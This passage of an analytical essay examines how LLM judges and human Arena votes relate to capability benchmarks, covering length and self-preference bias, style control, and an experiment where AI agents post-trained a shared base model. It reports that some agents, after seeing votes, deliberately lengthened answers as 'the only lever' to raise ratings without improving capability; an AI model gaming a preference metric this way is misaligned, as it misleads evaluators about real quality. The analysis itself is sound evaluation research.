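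It is unclear how strongly current judges favor longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. By contrast, *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of its five judges preferred longer answers, while one, Claude Sonnet 4, preferred concise ones.

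The figures near zero are also surprising because a judge that often agrees with people should show some correlation with length, even if length has no effect on its verdicts. Norman and colleagues' judges matched 79% to 85% of the human verdicts on MT-Bench, with ties excluded, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes from the answers' surface form alone.

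The bias can also reverse. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five judges from 2026 penalized the padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. If one benchmark's judge rewards padding and another's penalizes it, the bias lowers the correlation between the benchmarks. The newer judges still react to emotional tone about as much as the older ones did. Tone could create a factor, as length can, if a model keeps the same tone across benchmarks.

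A judge may also favor answers from its own model family. If several chat benchmarks use judges from one company, this bias would raise the scores of that company's models on all of them. The bias is hard to measure because a strong family's answers are often better, so even an unbiased judge would prefer them. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers from all four, though no judge graded its own answers. The obvious measure of bias, a judge's support for its own family minus its support for the others, correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers.

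The researchers therefore compared how different judges scored the same family's answers. Gemma's answers received 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and 45.9% on average from the other three. All four families got more support from their own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Most of this advantage seems to come from familiarity, since it fell by 61% after the researchers adjusted for how predictable the text was to each judge. The average advantage of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in AlpacaEval's top ten.

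Other studies disagree about how general this is. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' names made little difference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that apparent self-preference disappeared once controls were added. Without them, some of its ten judges scored their own answers higher than others' and some scored them lower. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge that cannot solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. A fair test would compare this with how the judge treats an equally poor answer from another model.

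### Do different judges provide independent evidence?

Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), r was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items out of 1,000, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. With errors this similar, even a thousand judges would be worth only about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between families, so mixing families helps only somewhat.

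Agreement between two LLM-judged benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence of convergent validity than it looks. However, shared mistakes create a factor only if they favor particular models. If the judges fail on the same hard questions and this affects all models equally, the ranking will not change.

A single judge may also fail to rate two qualities separately. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) includes a factor analysis of GPT-4o's ratings of answers on Arena-Hard. Correctness, completeness and style all loaded at about 0.8 on one factor, and the full set of loadings implies a correlation of about 0.81 between rated correctness and rated style. Better models may be better at both, but the judge may also rate an answer as more correct because of its style.

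Changing a judge's instructions doesn't necessarily change its scores much. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' fixed answers to 500 mathematics and coding prompts. Running the judge again with the same instructions changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. Telling it to put accuracy first changed the outcome on 26.9%, and the overall score moved by only half a point. The judge may already have been comparing answers to such prompts mostly on accuracy, so the same instruction might have a larger effect on open-ended questions.

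Chen and colleagues edited claims about scientific results to test more directly whether judges notice a change in substance. Seven judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit changed only the wording. They changed their verdict only 31.9% of the time when an edit changed how far the claim went beyond its evidence.

Predicting people's votes and recognizing correct answers also seem to be partly different skills. Norman and colleagues compared their judges with human preferences on MT-Bench and with objectively correct labels on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and second to last on JudgeBench. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.51, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.77. Part of the mismatch is probably noise, because the judges' MT-Bench scores are close together.

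These results make a judge factor plausible on chat benchmarks, but it can't explain everything that preference scores share. Arena's voters are people, so a bias found only in LLMs would lower the correlation between LLM-judged benchmarks and Arena. Arena and these benchmarks agree closely, so people and LLM judges must be responding to something in common.

### A study that would separate construct from method

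No study has scored both chat preference and capability by several methods on the same answers. A benchmark that always uses one judge with one prompt can't be used to measure how much the judge contributes to the scores. Investigators have to vary the scorer or have correct labels for comparison. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) calculated a common reliability coefficient from Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, 4.7% of which were wrong, and got 0.5223. Error-free verdicts gave almost the same value, 0.5231.

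Campbell and Fiske's design would do both. At least a hundred language models would answer the same prompts, and each model's answers would get six scores.

| Method | Correctness | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| People | Experts choose the more correct answer | Users choose the answer they would rather receive |
| LLM judges | Judges choose the more correct answer | Judges choose the better answer |
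| Fixed rules | Answer keys and software tests | A preset formula based on what users do, such as copying an answer or asking again |

People and LLM judges should compare answers in pairs for both preference and correctness. If they compared pairs for preference but graded single answers for correctness, we couldn't separate the effect of the scoring format from the effect of what is being measured. The two nearly coincide in Desai and colleagues' regression. The prompts should have checkable answers and resemble what people ask in practice. Judges should come from several families, see each pair in both orders and never grade their own family's answers. Comparing scores from random halves of the prompts would show how reliable each score is, which matters most for the human scores. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

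Six scores give 15 correlations of three kinds. The next table shows the correlations expected under different explanations, assuming every score has a loading of 0.8 on its construct. In the columns with two constructs, the constructs correlate at 0.7. A method effect adds 0.25 to the correlation between two scores that share a method.

| Pairs of scores | Two constructs, no method effect | Two constructs and a method effect | One construct and a method effect |
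|---|---|---|---|
| Same construct, different methods (6 pairs) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Different constructs, same method (3 pairs) | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Different constructs, different methods (6 pairs) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

In the middle column, sharing a method raises the correlation more than sharing a construct does, even though there are two constructs. Format can therefore matter more than the construct, as in Desai and colleagues' results, even when the constructs are real. The comparison between the first and last rows, where the methods always differ, distinguishes one construct from two. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar separation of trait, method and error for language models, but excludes arithmetic and code, where correctness is easiest to check.

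An analyst could also fit one model to all 15 correlations at once. The model would have ten unknowns: six loadings, the correlation between the constructs, and one method effect for each of the three methods. That would leave five degrees of freedom for testing whether the model fits the data.

The hardest score to construct is the one that measures preference by a fixed rule. No answer key records what people like, and a rule based on copying is imperfect because users may copy an answer for reasons other than liking it. The equations could still be solved without this score, but the analysis would count any bias that people and LLM judges share as part of preference.

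## How much of a preference score is style?

In August 2024, Arena ranked the small model GPT-4o-mini higher, and Anthropic's Claude models lower, than many users expected from their own experience. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, suspected that voters were rewarding the style of answers as well as their content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, a method for estimating that effect. Style control changed some models' ranks a great deal and left others unchanged. It is hard to say whether the method removes only bias or some real quality too.

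### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that model A beats model B are a − b, the difference between their strengths. Style control adds a term for each feature of style:

log-odds that A beats B = a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z terms compare the two answers in length and in their numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Each γ is a coefficient that measures how strongly that difference moves votes. The software estimates the coefficients and all the models' strengths together, from the same votes. LMSYS calculates each difference as

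z = (A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

and then rescales it so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

The software can separate length from strength only because each model's answers vary in length. If model A beats model B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the software attributes the extra wins to length. If each model's answers were always the same length, the votes would contain almost no information for separating length from strength.

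Suppose that A leads B by 50 points without style control, so voters choose A about 57% of the time. On Arena's scale, 400 points equal ln 10 in log-odds, so 50 points equal 0.288. A typically writes 800 tokens and B writes 400, which gives a difference of 400 / 1,200 = 0.33. Suppose also that this is one standard deviation among all pairs of answers, so that z is 1 after rescaling. LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length. If the answers don't differ in formatting, then

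a − b = 0.288 − 0.249 × 1 = 0.039

The model predicts that voters would choose A only 51% of the time if both answers were equally long, which corresponds to a lead of about 7 points. It attributes the other 43 points of A's lead to length.

### How much Arena's rankings changed

The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, so LMSYS called length the dominant factor. But answers with many lists also tend to be long, and when LMSYS left length out of the model, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111.

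The next table shows the overall ranks of six models. Models can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Controlling for formatting changed Claude 3 Opus's rank more than controlling for length did, even though length has the larger coefficient. A coefficient describes how much a difference in style affects one vote, but a model's change in rank also depends on how consistently its style differs from its competitors'. Across the 20 models LMSYS lists, the Spearman correlation between the ranks with and without style control is about 0.76. Most models moved by only a few places, and Grok-2-mini alone accounts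 for about two fifths of the mismatch.

In *SEAL Showdown* (2025), Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, found a similar pattern on its own leaderboard. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of comparisons, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

In April 2025, Arena researchers Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. They used a language model to classify answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, and also counted emoji. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure doesn't account for which models wrote the answers or how long they were. In the regression, which accounts for both, every coefficient for tone was smaller than 0.05, compared with 0.238 for length. A more positive tone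 didn't always help, either, since very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues attributed this to prompts such as "Roast me".

Sentiment control lowered the ranks of Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7's. Arena wrote, in a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version of Maverick "to optimize for human preference". Without any style control, the experimental version ranks high, at ninth, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the example ranking that accompanies LMArena's open-source software, *Arena-Rank*.

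Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, which its *FAQ* describes as an extension of the Bradley-Terry ratings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard stopped applying style control by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there. This implies that style control is the default elsewhere. If so, Gemini 4 Carbon's 25-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 was already adjusted for length and formatting, so those features are unlikely to explain it.

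The same technique can correct for things other than style. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats. It added one term for voters' tendency to favor the answer on the left, and another for the advantage of a model from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat.

### The same correction for an LLM judge

AlpacaEval, whose judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, adopted a length correction a few months before Arena did. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Yann Dubois and colleagues, 2024) fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difficulty of the prompt and the difference in length. It then sets the length term to zero and predicts the model's win rate if its answers were as long as the reference model's.

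Their length term is

tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

The tanh function levels off quickly. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76 and a difference of three gives 0.995, so using tanh in the regression means assuming that further padding soon stops helping an answer.

The correction made the benchmark harder to manipulate. Before it, Dubois and colleagues could move the reference model's win rate against its own normal answers between 23% and 64% by telling it to be concise or detailed. After the correction, the range was 42% to 52%. The benchmark's Spearman correlation with Arena also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena had no style control then, so its ratings still reflected voters' own taste for length. The higher correlation therefore suggests that the judge had favored long answers more than the voters did.

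### Adding accuracy to the model

Arena's style control doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) added such a measure in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They analyzed 128,317 English-language comparisons between 105 models, from data that Arena released for parts of 2024 and 2025. An LLM judge, GLM 5.2, scored all 256,634 answers for factual accuracy from 0 to 10, with instructions to ignore style, length and helpfulness.

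They also recorded thirteen features of each answer: its length, its readability, its numbers of headers, bold phrases, numbered lists and bulleted lists, whether it had tables, emoji or links, whether its tone was positive or negative, and two kinds of hedging. Their choice model, of a type that economists use to study demand for products, gives each answer a value for each user:

value = tastes × features + model effect − accuracy weight × loss + chance

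The loss is the penalty for scoring below 10. It can only grow as the score falls, but it can grow by a different amount at each step. The model effect covers whatever makes a language model's answers more or less popular, apart from their measured accuracy and style. Users choose the answer with the higher value or reject both, and a tie counts as half a win for each. The values also depend on the kind of prompt and a few attributes of the language model.

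Users differ in their tastes and in how much weight they give accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues used the overall pattern of votes to estimate how widely users differ, without linking votes by the same person. For example, if some users love emoji and others hate them, votes will be harder to predict from the other differences between two answers when only one has emoji. But anything else that makes those votes less predictable could produce much the same pattern.

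The next table gives the chance that a user with average tastes picks the first of two answers that are otherwise identical.

| First answer compared with the second | Chance of picking the first | Differences among users |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 instead of 3 | 73% | 16% give accuracy no weight |
| Accuracy of 10 instead of 7 | 57% | 16% give accuracy no weight |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% | 9% prefer the shorter answer |
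| Has a table | 54% | 42% prefer no table |
| Has emoji | 52% | 46% prefer no emoji |

Accuracy affects votes the most across its full range, and the average user almost never picks an answer that scores 0. But most of that effect comes from improvements at the bottom of the scale. Making an answer one standard deviation longer, or about three times as long judging by the spread of the data, wins more votes than raising its accuracy from 7 to 10. Fradkin and colleagues collected answers from ten leading models of 2025, and 82% of the answers scored 7 or higher, so strong models are often compared on answers where length can easily outweigh the difference in accuracy.

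The votes also support this. When the judge's scores put one answer in a higher accuracy band (0–3, 4–6 or 7–10) than the other, that answer won 64% of the time. The less accurate answer therefore won more than a third of these comparisons, although some of the judge's scores were surely wrong.

### What benchmark scores explain

Language models with higher benchmark scores also won more votes. Fradkin and colleagues used a 2025 version of the Artificial Analysis index, built from seven benchmarks. When their statistical model included only which language models took part, an extra ten points on the index went with a gain of 0.25 in log-odds, enough to win 56% of votes. When they added style and judged accuracy, the gain fell to 0.11, or 53% of votes. Those two factors together seem to account for more than half of the benchmark advantage. Because they were added together, the drop can't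 be divided between more correct answers and better presentation.

The remaining 0.11 could reflect abilities that an accuracy score misses, such as giving a deeper explanation, or more careful post-training for conversation.

Models' average accuracy correlated substantially with their benchmark index (0.66), but differences between those averages accounted for only 9% of the variance in accuracy. The other 91% was among answers from the same model, partly because some prompts are harder than others and partly because the judge made errors. Answers also vary by chance. When Fradkin and colleagues had nine models answer 497 prompts five times each, one model's repeated answers to the same prompt differed in estimated value about as much as models differed in their suitability for a particular prompt.

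A benchmark average is weak evidence of which of two answers to an everyday question is more accurate. Over thousands of votes, the random differences cancel, leaving the difference between the models' averages. Arena's ratings can therefore follow capability closely even though many individual votes don't.

### Voters disagree about style

Emoji had almost no effect in Chen and colleagues' regression, with a coefficient of −0.004. Fradkin and colleagues also found a small average effect, but it varied widely among users. Votes from users who like emoji and users who dislike them largely cancel out, so controlling for emoji barely changes ratings even though emoji decide many votes. Links divide users even more. A user whose taste for links is one standard deviation above average would choose an answer with a link about 81% of the time, and a user one standard deviation below average would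 do so about 17% of the time.

Fradkin and colleagues are less certain about how many users ignore accuracy. Their 16% estimate assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Without that assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer inaccurate answers fits the data equally well. A model with three groups of users predicted held-out votes somewhat better, and it put 35% of users in a group that gives accuracy almost no weight. Users differ a great deal in all three models, but the share who care about accuracy changes from one model to the next.

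Fradkin and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with the estimated tastes to see how much these differences matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the ten models for the average user, but a different model was best for 53% of the simulated users. They then tested picking the best of the ten models' answers for each prompt against always using Gemini. Picking by average tastes won 54% of the time, and picking by each user's own tastes won 65%. The models chosen for individual users averaged 63 on the benchmark index, compared with 70 for Gemini. Users could apparently get answers they like more from models that are less capable on average.

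Switching models may not be necessary. Fradkin and colleagues gave Gemini up to four instructions based on a simulated user's tastes, such as to be concise or use tables. The new answers won 68% of the time with that user and 49% with the average user, and changes in accuracy contributed little to the gain. However, the choice model used to choose the instructions also predicted the votes, and no real people voted. Its predictions favor answers with links, whether or not the links work. When links were given no value, the win rate with the simulated user was 61%.

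The largest uncertainty is whether these are lasting tastes. Fradkin and colleagues say they can't tell whether people disagree with each other or the same person wants different things on different occasions.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked the models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. On average, a user's own ranking correlated with the overall ranking at 0.43 with Elo ratings and at only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that most users' preferences differ substantially from the overall ranking.

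I think sparse data could explain much of the disagreement between individual users' rankings and the overall one. The average user sent 59 prompts to compare 20 models, so each model appeared in about six of that user's comparisons. A model that wins its only comparison gets an extremely high Bradley-Terry strength, which makes the near-zero correlation especially hard to trust. If users' rankings had a reliability of 0.19, which is plausible with so few votes, they would correlate with the overall ranking at about 0.43 even if all users had identical tastes. Splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the disagreement is real.

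### Does style control remove real quality?

A long answer may win because length itself impresses voters, or because it includes a step of reasoning or a warning that the shorter answer lacks. Sometimes style is also part of what the user needs. For example, a comparison of six phones is easier to use as a table than as a page of text.

Style control can't separate the effect of length from the effect of any unmeasured quality that tends to come with it, so its coefficient for length includes both. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of an answer to a reasoning question that explains its steps, which makes it both longer and better.

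In the worked example, the coefficient of 0.249 removed 43 of A's 50 points. If 0.10 of that coefficient came from useful content in longer answers, the right correction would be 0.149, or 26 points, and A would lead by 24 points instead of 7. If longer answers generally contain more useful content, the fairest estimate lies between the ratings with and without style control, provided that the model includes every feature of style that matters.

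Style control may overcorrect on Scale AI's leaderboard, where it also adjusts for the difference in loading time between two answers. Users tended to prefer the slower answer, and controlling for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful work. But reasoning takes time, and the reasoning versions of Claude did win more often on difficult prompts. For those prompts, the control removes some of the benefit of reasoning along with any bias toward slow answers.

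The same leaderboard also provides a good argument for style control. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text through the API that Scale AI used, even where headers and lists would have helped. Controlling for formatting raised it from ninth place to fifth. A developer can add formatting with a short instruction, so a low rating for plain text would understate how useful o3 could be. Fradkin and colleagues' experiment supports this argument, since instructions changed Gemini's style considerably without retraining.

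Liu (2026), in *chatbot arena analysis*, tried to show that style matters apart from quality. Liu predicted about 98,000 Arena votes from eleven features of the text, such as word count and bold phrases, without using its meaning, and got an AUC of 0.656, where 0.5 is chance. Among pairs of models with similar overall win rates, those win rates hardly predicted the vote (0.53), but style still predicted it slightly (0.585). Liu concludes that the top of Arena "has become a beauty pageant" and that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models.

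An AUC of 0.585 doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Two models with equal win rates can still give answers of very different quality to a particular prompt, as the 9% figure from Fradkin and colleagues implies. Matching the models therefore leaves most of the variation in accuracy, and style could still be a sign of the better answer. This explanation fits less well with Liu's finding that the coefficient for word count fell by 76% in close matchups, while paragraphs and bullet points became more important.

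Fradkin and colleagues' results are better evidence, because they compare answers with the same accuracy score, and the longer one still wins. Factual accuracy therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect of length. But their judge didn't score helpfulness, so the longer answer could still be more complete. The accuracy scores also contain errors. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored a sample, its accuracy bands matched the original ones for 81% of answers overall, but for only 46% of those in the middle band. Such errors make accuracy look less important than it is, and if longer answers are truly more accurate, some of the effect of accuracy will be attributed to length.

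Arena's method also applies one length coefficient to every prompt. Fradkin and colleagues found that the average user chooses the longer answer 60% of the time on a typical prompt but 66% on prompts where length is moderately more valuable. A single coefficient corrects too much where users need detail and too little where they don't. Arena roughly addresses this problem by treating search differently, but separate coefficients for different kinds of prompts would be more precise.

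In the best test, editors or software would change only an answer's style, and the site would show each voter a randomly chosen version. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomized trials of length and formatting. Such trials would show how much voters like length itself, but not whether a clear layout should count as quality. A company choosing a chatbot for the public has good reason to count layout and use the uncontrolled ratings. The controlled ratings are more relevant to whether votes and benchmarks measure the same thing, though they probably also remove some credit for useful content.

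## Do preference and benchmark scores move together when a model is retrained?

Arena ratings and capability scores correlate at up to 0.93 across models, but those models differ in size, pretraining and developer. Retraining does not change a model's size or most of its knowledge, so raising one score won't necessarily raise the other. Even Kearns, who treats parameter count as a cause of benchmark scores in a statistical model, warns that the analysis does not allow causal inference.

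### A high correlation can hide a trade-off

Suppose a company builds a small, a medium and a large model and tunes each in three ways. Each step up in size adds 20 points to the benchmark score and 100 to the preference rating. Tuning for tests raises the benchmark score by 5 points and lowers the rating by 25, while tuning for chat does the reverse. Each cell gives the benchmark score, then the rating.

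| Size | Tuned for tests | Balanced | Tuned for chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 45 and 975 | 40 and 1,000 | 35 and 1,025 |
| Medium | 65 and 1,075 | 60 and 1,100 | 55 and 1,125 |
| Large | 85 and 1,175 | 80 and 1,200 | 75 and 1,225 |

Across the nine models, the two scores correlate at 0.88, and each extra benchmark point goes with 4.4 more rating points. But tuning a balanced model for tests lowers its rating by 25 points, whereas this trend would predict a rise of 22. With size held fixed, the partial correlation is −1. The overall correlation is high only because size affects the scores much more than tuning does.

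Real correlations can also change sign with the choice of models. Across 4,576 language models, scores on MATH and on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, correlate at about 0.5, but in a selected group of 188 of those models, the correlation is −0.64. *BenchScope* (2026) attributes the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation in the larger sample is still 0.32 after adjusting for size, while it is −0.68 among the 111 selected models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The way the 188 models were chosen probably matters too.

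### Ten agents train the same base model

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in size and pretraining by starting every model from the same NVIDIA base model, which has about 30 billion parameters. Ten leading AI models, including GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, worked as agents, and each post-trained its own copy. In the first stage, which began in late September 2026, each agent had up to six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 for its own model calls. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and picked the final version. The agents were told to produce the strongest model possible and that both hidden tests and people would judge it, but their instructions named no benchmark.

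Huang and colleagues measured each model's progress toward NVIDIA Instruct, the company's own post-trained version of the base model:

progress = 100 × (model's score − base model's score) / (NVIDIA Instruct's score − base model's score)

On GPQA, for example, the base model scored 14.6 and NVIDIA Instruct scored 66.0. The model that GPT-6 Astra trained scored 46.0, which is 61% of the way from the base model's score to NVIDIA Instruct's. A model's overall progress is the median of this percentage over 12 benchmarks. The Astra-trained model had the highest overall progress of the ten models, at 76%, and the lowest was 32%.

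People then compared the models' answers in blind pairwise votes at a language model conference in San Francisco and online. Huang and colleagues calculated the first-stage ratings from 795 votes, with and without Arena's style control.

### What voters rewarded in the first stage

Benchmark progress correlated with the ratings at 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. Since the models shared a base model, this correlation must come from post-training. With ten models, the 95% interval for 0.73 runs from about 0.2 to 0.93. Some benchmarks correlated with the votes much more strongly than others.

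| Benchmark | Scored by | Correlation with rating, no style control |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench (chat) | LLM judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | LLM judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Software tests | 0.82 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Answer key | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | Answer key | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | Answer key | −0.30 |

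The 0.73 correlation overstates how closely capability followed the votes, because the 12 benchmarks used to calculate it include three conversation tests scored by an LLM judge, among them WildBench and Arena-Hard. Without those three, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.5, and ten models are too few to distinguish that from zero.

GPQA's 0.77 may also partly reflect a penalty for models that did not finish their answers properly, rather than voters noticing which models were better at science. Huang and colleagues' version requires a final line of the form "Answer: X". The model that Step 5 Preview trained left this line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, far below random guessing. The model that Muse Spark 1.3 trained scored 10.3%, partly because its reasoning often ran past the limit. Voters also rated both models low.

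The Muse-trained model is also the main reason for AIME's low correlation. Its agent trained it on long reasoning traces, and it scored 66.7% on AIME, compared with 21.7% for NVIDIA Instruct with reasoning turned off, but it ranked eighth of ten with voters. In 8.6% of its chat answers, the hidden reasoning used up the limit and the site had to ask for a final answer. AIME has only 30 problems, and three of the models solved none, so its correlation with votes is very imprecise.

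The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when the two answers were similar in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. A model's median answer length and its benchmark progress each had a correlation of 0.72 with its style-controlled rating. They also correlated with each other, at about 0.54, so length could explain part of the agreement between benchmarks and votes. With length held fixed, the partial correlation between progress and rating is about 0.57, which suggests that length doesn't explain all of the agreement.

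### What changed after training on votes

In the second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model, along with both answers to every prompt, and had three more days to improve the model. Huang and colleagues then repeated the benchmarks and ran a new round of voting. NVIDIA Instruct was the same in both rounds, so they measured each model's rating change relative to it.

| Trained by | Change in benchmark progress | Change in style-controlled rating | Median answer length in tokens |
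|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +4 | +172 | 61 → 508 |
| Step 5 Preview | +1 | +98 | 326 → 322 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | −18 | +68 | 342 → 460 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | +3 | +60 | 269 → 375 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +3 | +45 | 358 → 382 |
| Grok 4.7 | −1 | +10 | 454 → 401 |
| GLM-5.3 | −2 | +9 | 523 → 414 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +11 | +6 | 519 → 305 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | −13 | 394 → 468 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | +4 | −14 | 335 → 322 |

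The correlation between benchmark progress and style-controlled rating fell from 0.72 to 0.30 (without style control, from 0.73 to 0.19). The changes in the two scores correlated at −0.19, so models that improved more on benchmarks did not tend to rise more in rating. Changes in answer length correlated more strongly with changes in rating, at about 0.61, even though the ratings were already adjusted for length.

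The DeepSeek-trained model is the clearest case of the preference rating rising with little change in benchmark scores. It came last in the first stage, when its median answer was 61 tokens long. DeepSeek's agent then trained it on the answers that had won votes and wrote it a new system prompt. The model gained 172 rating points but only 4 points of benchmark progress. Its new answers were longer and probably more complete, and its WildBench score also rose, from −27.2 to −17.3.

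Some agents deliberately aimed for longer answers. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its system prompt and training answers to encourage longer responses. Another used an automatic scorer to choose between versions, and the scorer agreed with the votes about as well as length alone did. Others responded to real faults that the votes revealed, such as repetition, incomplete answers and needless refusals. The Step-trained model gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before.

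The Astra-trained model showed the reverse pattern, with the largest benchmark gain (to 87% of the way to NVIDIA Instruct) but almost no change in its rating. Its answers became much shorter, which may have lost it some votes. With style control, it was level with NVIDIA Instruct in both stages, although Instruct did better on most benchmarks. Without style control, voters preferred Instruct. In a short extra round that compared the leading models and included web searches, Instruct won 39 of its 65 comparisons with the Astra-trained model and lost 18.

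### How strong is the evidence from the second stage?

The correlation of −0.19 is too uncertain to show that votes and benchmarks measure unrelated things. With ten models, its interval runs from about −0.73 to 0.50, so a moderate positive relation is still possible. The fall from 0.72 to 0.30 is also uncertain. If the two stages were independent samples, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

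Changes are also harder to measure than levels, because each change includes the errors of two measurements. Judging by the published margins of error, about a third of the variance in the rating changes is noise. The benchmark changes are even harder to interpret, because eight of the ten were between −2 and +4 points, and one more correct answer on AIME moves a model's progress on that test by 18 points. The median reduces the effect of such jumps but doesn't remove it.

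WildBench, also a preference score, followed the votes closely in both stages, so if changes were easy to measure, changes in WildBench should follow changes in rating. The correlation between those changes, calculated from the published scores, is only about 0.26. Since even two preference scores barely moved together in this experiment, the lack of a relation between changes in rating and changes in capability benchmarks is weak evidence that votes and benchmarks measure different things.

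The MiniMax-trained model gained 68 rating points and lost 18 points of progress, but much of the loss came from answer format, so these figures overstate the trade-off between votes and capability. In the second stage, 1,435 of its GPQA answers lacked the required final line, up from 80 in the first. Its scores rose on several other tests, including MMLU-Pro and AIME. Format can distort other models' benchmark scores too. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Artificial Analysis raised Llama 4 Scout's index score from 36 to 43 after it began to accept answers phrased as "The best answer is A".

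The MiniMax-trained model's format errors still count partly as a loss of capability, because following a stated format is a useful ability. Its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, also fell from 25.0 to 16.3. But the agent that trained it used the model's own answers to public prompts and mathematics problems, not the votes, so the case can't show that training for votes damages capability. Leaving this model out raises the second-stage correlation between progress and rating from 0.30 to about 0.43, while the correlation between the changes stays close to zero, at about −0.07.

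The voting also differed between stages. The coefficient for length rose from 0.17 in the first stage to 0.39 in the second, while the coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. The margins of error are wide, but the voters in each stage were different people asking different questions, and their tastes may well have differed too. If so, a model's rating could change even if its answers stayed the same.

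Eight of the ten models gained on NVIDIA Instruct, but this count depends on Instruct's first-stage rating, which has an interval from 990 to 1,200. If that rating was 50 points too high, only four models really gained. Such an error would shift all ten changes equally, so it wouldn't affect their correlation with the benchmarks. No control group had three more days without votes, so Huang and colleagues don't attribute the gains to feedback alone.

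The second stage shows that post-training can change a model's popularity a great deal while its benchmark average hardly changes. It provides much weaker evidence about how votes change when capability rises substantially, because only one model made a large benchmark gain. There is also slight evidence of a trade-off between types of benchmark. The median model gained 4 to 6 points of progress on three tests of chat and instruction following, and lost 2 to 4 points on SciCode and two knowledge tests.

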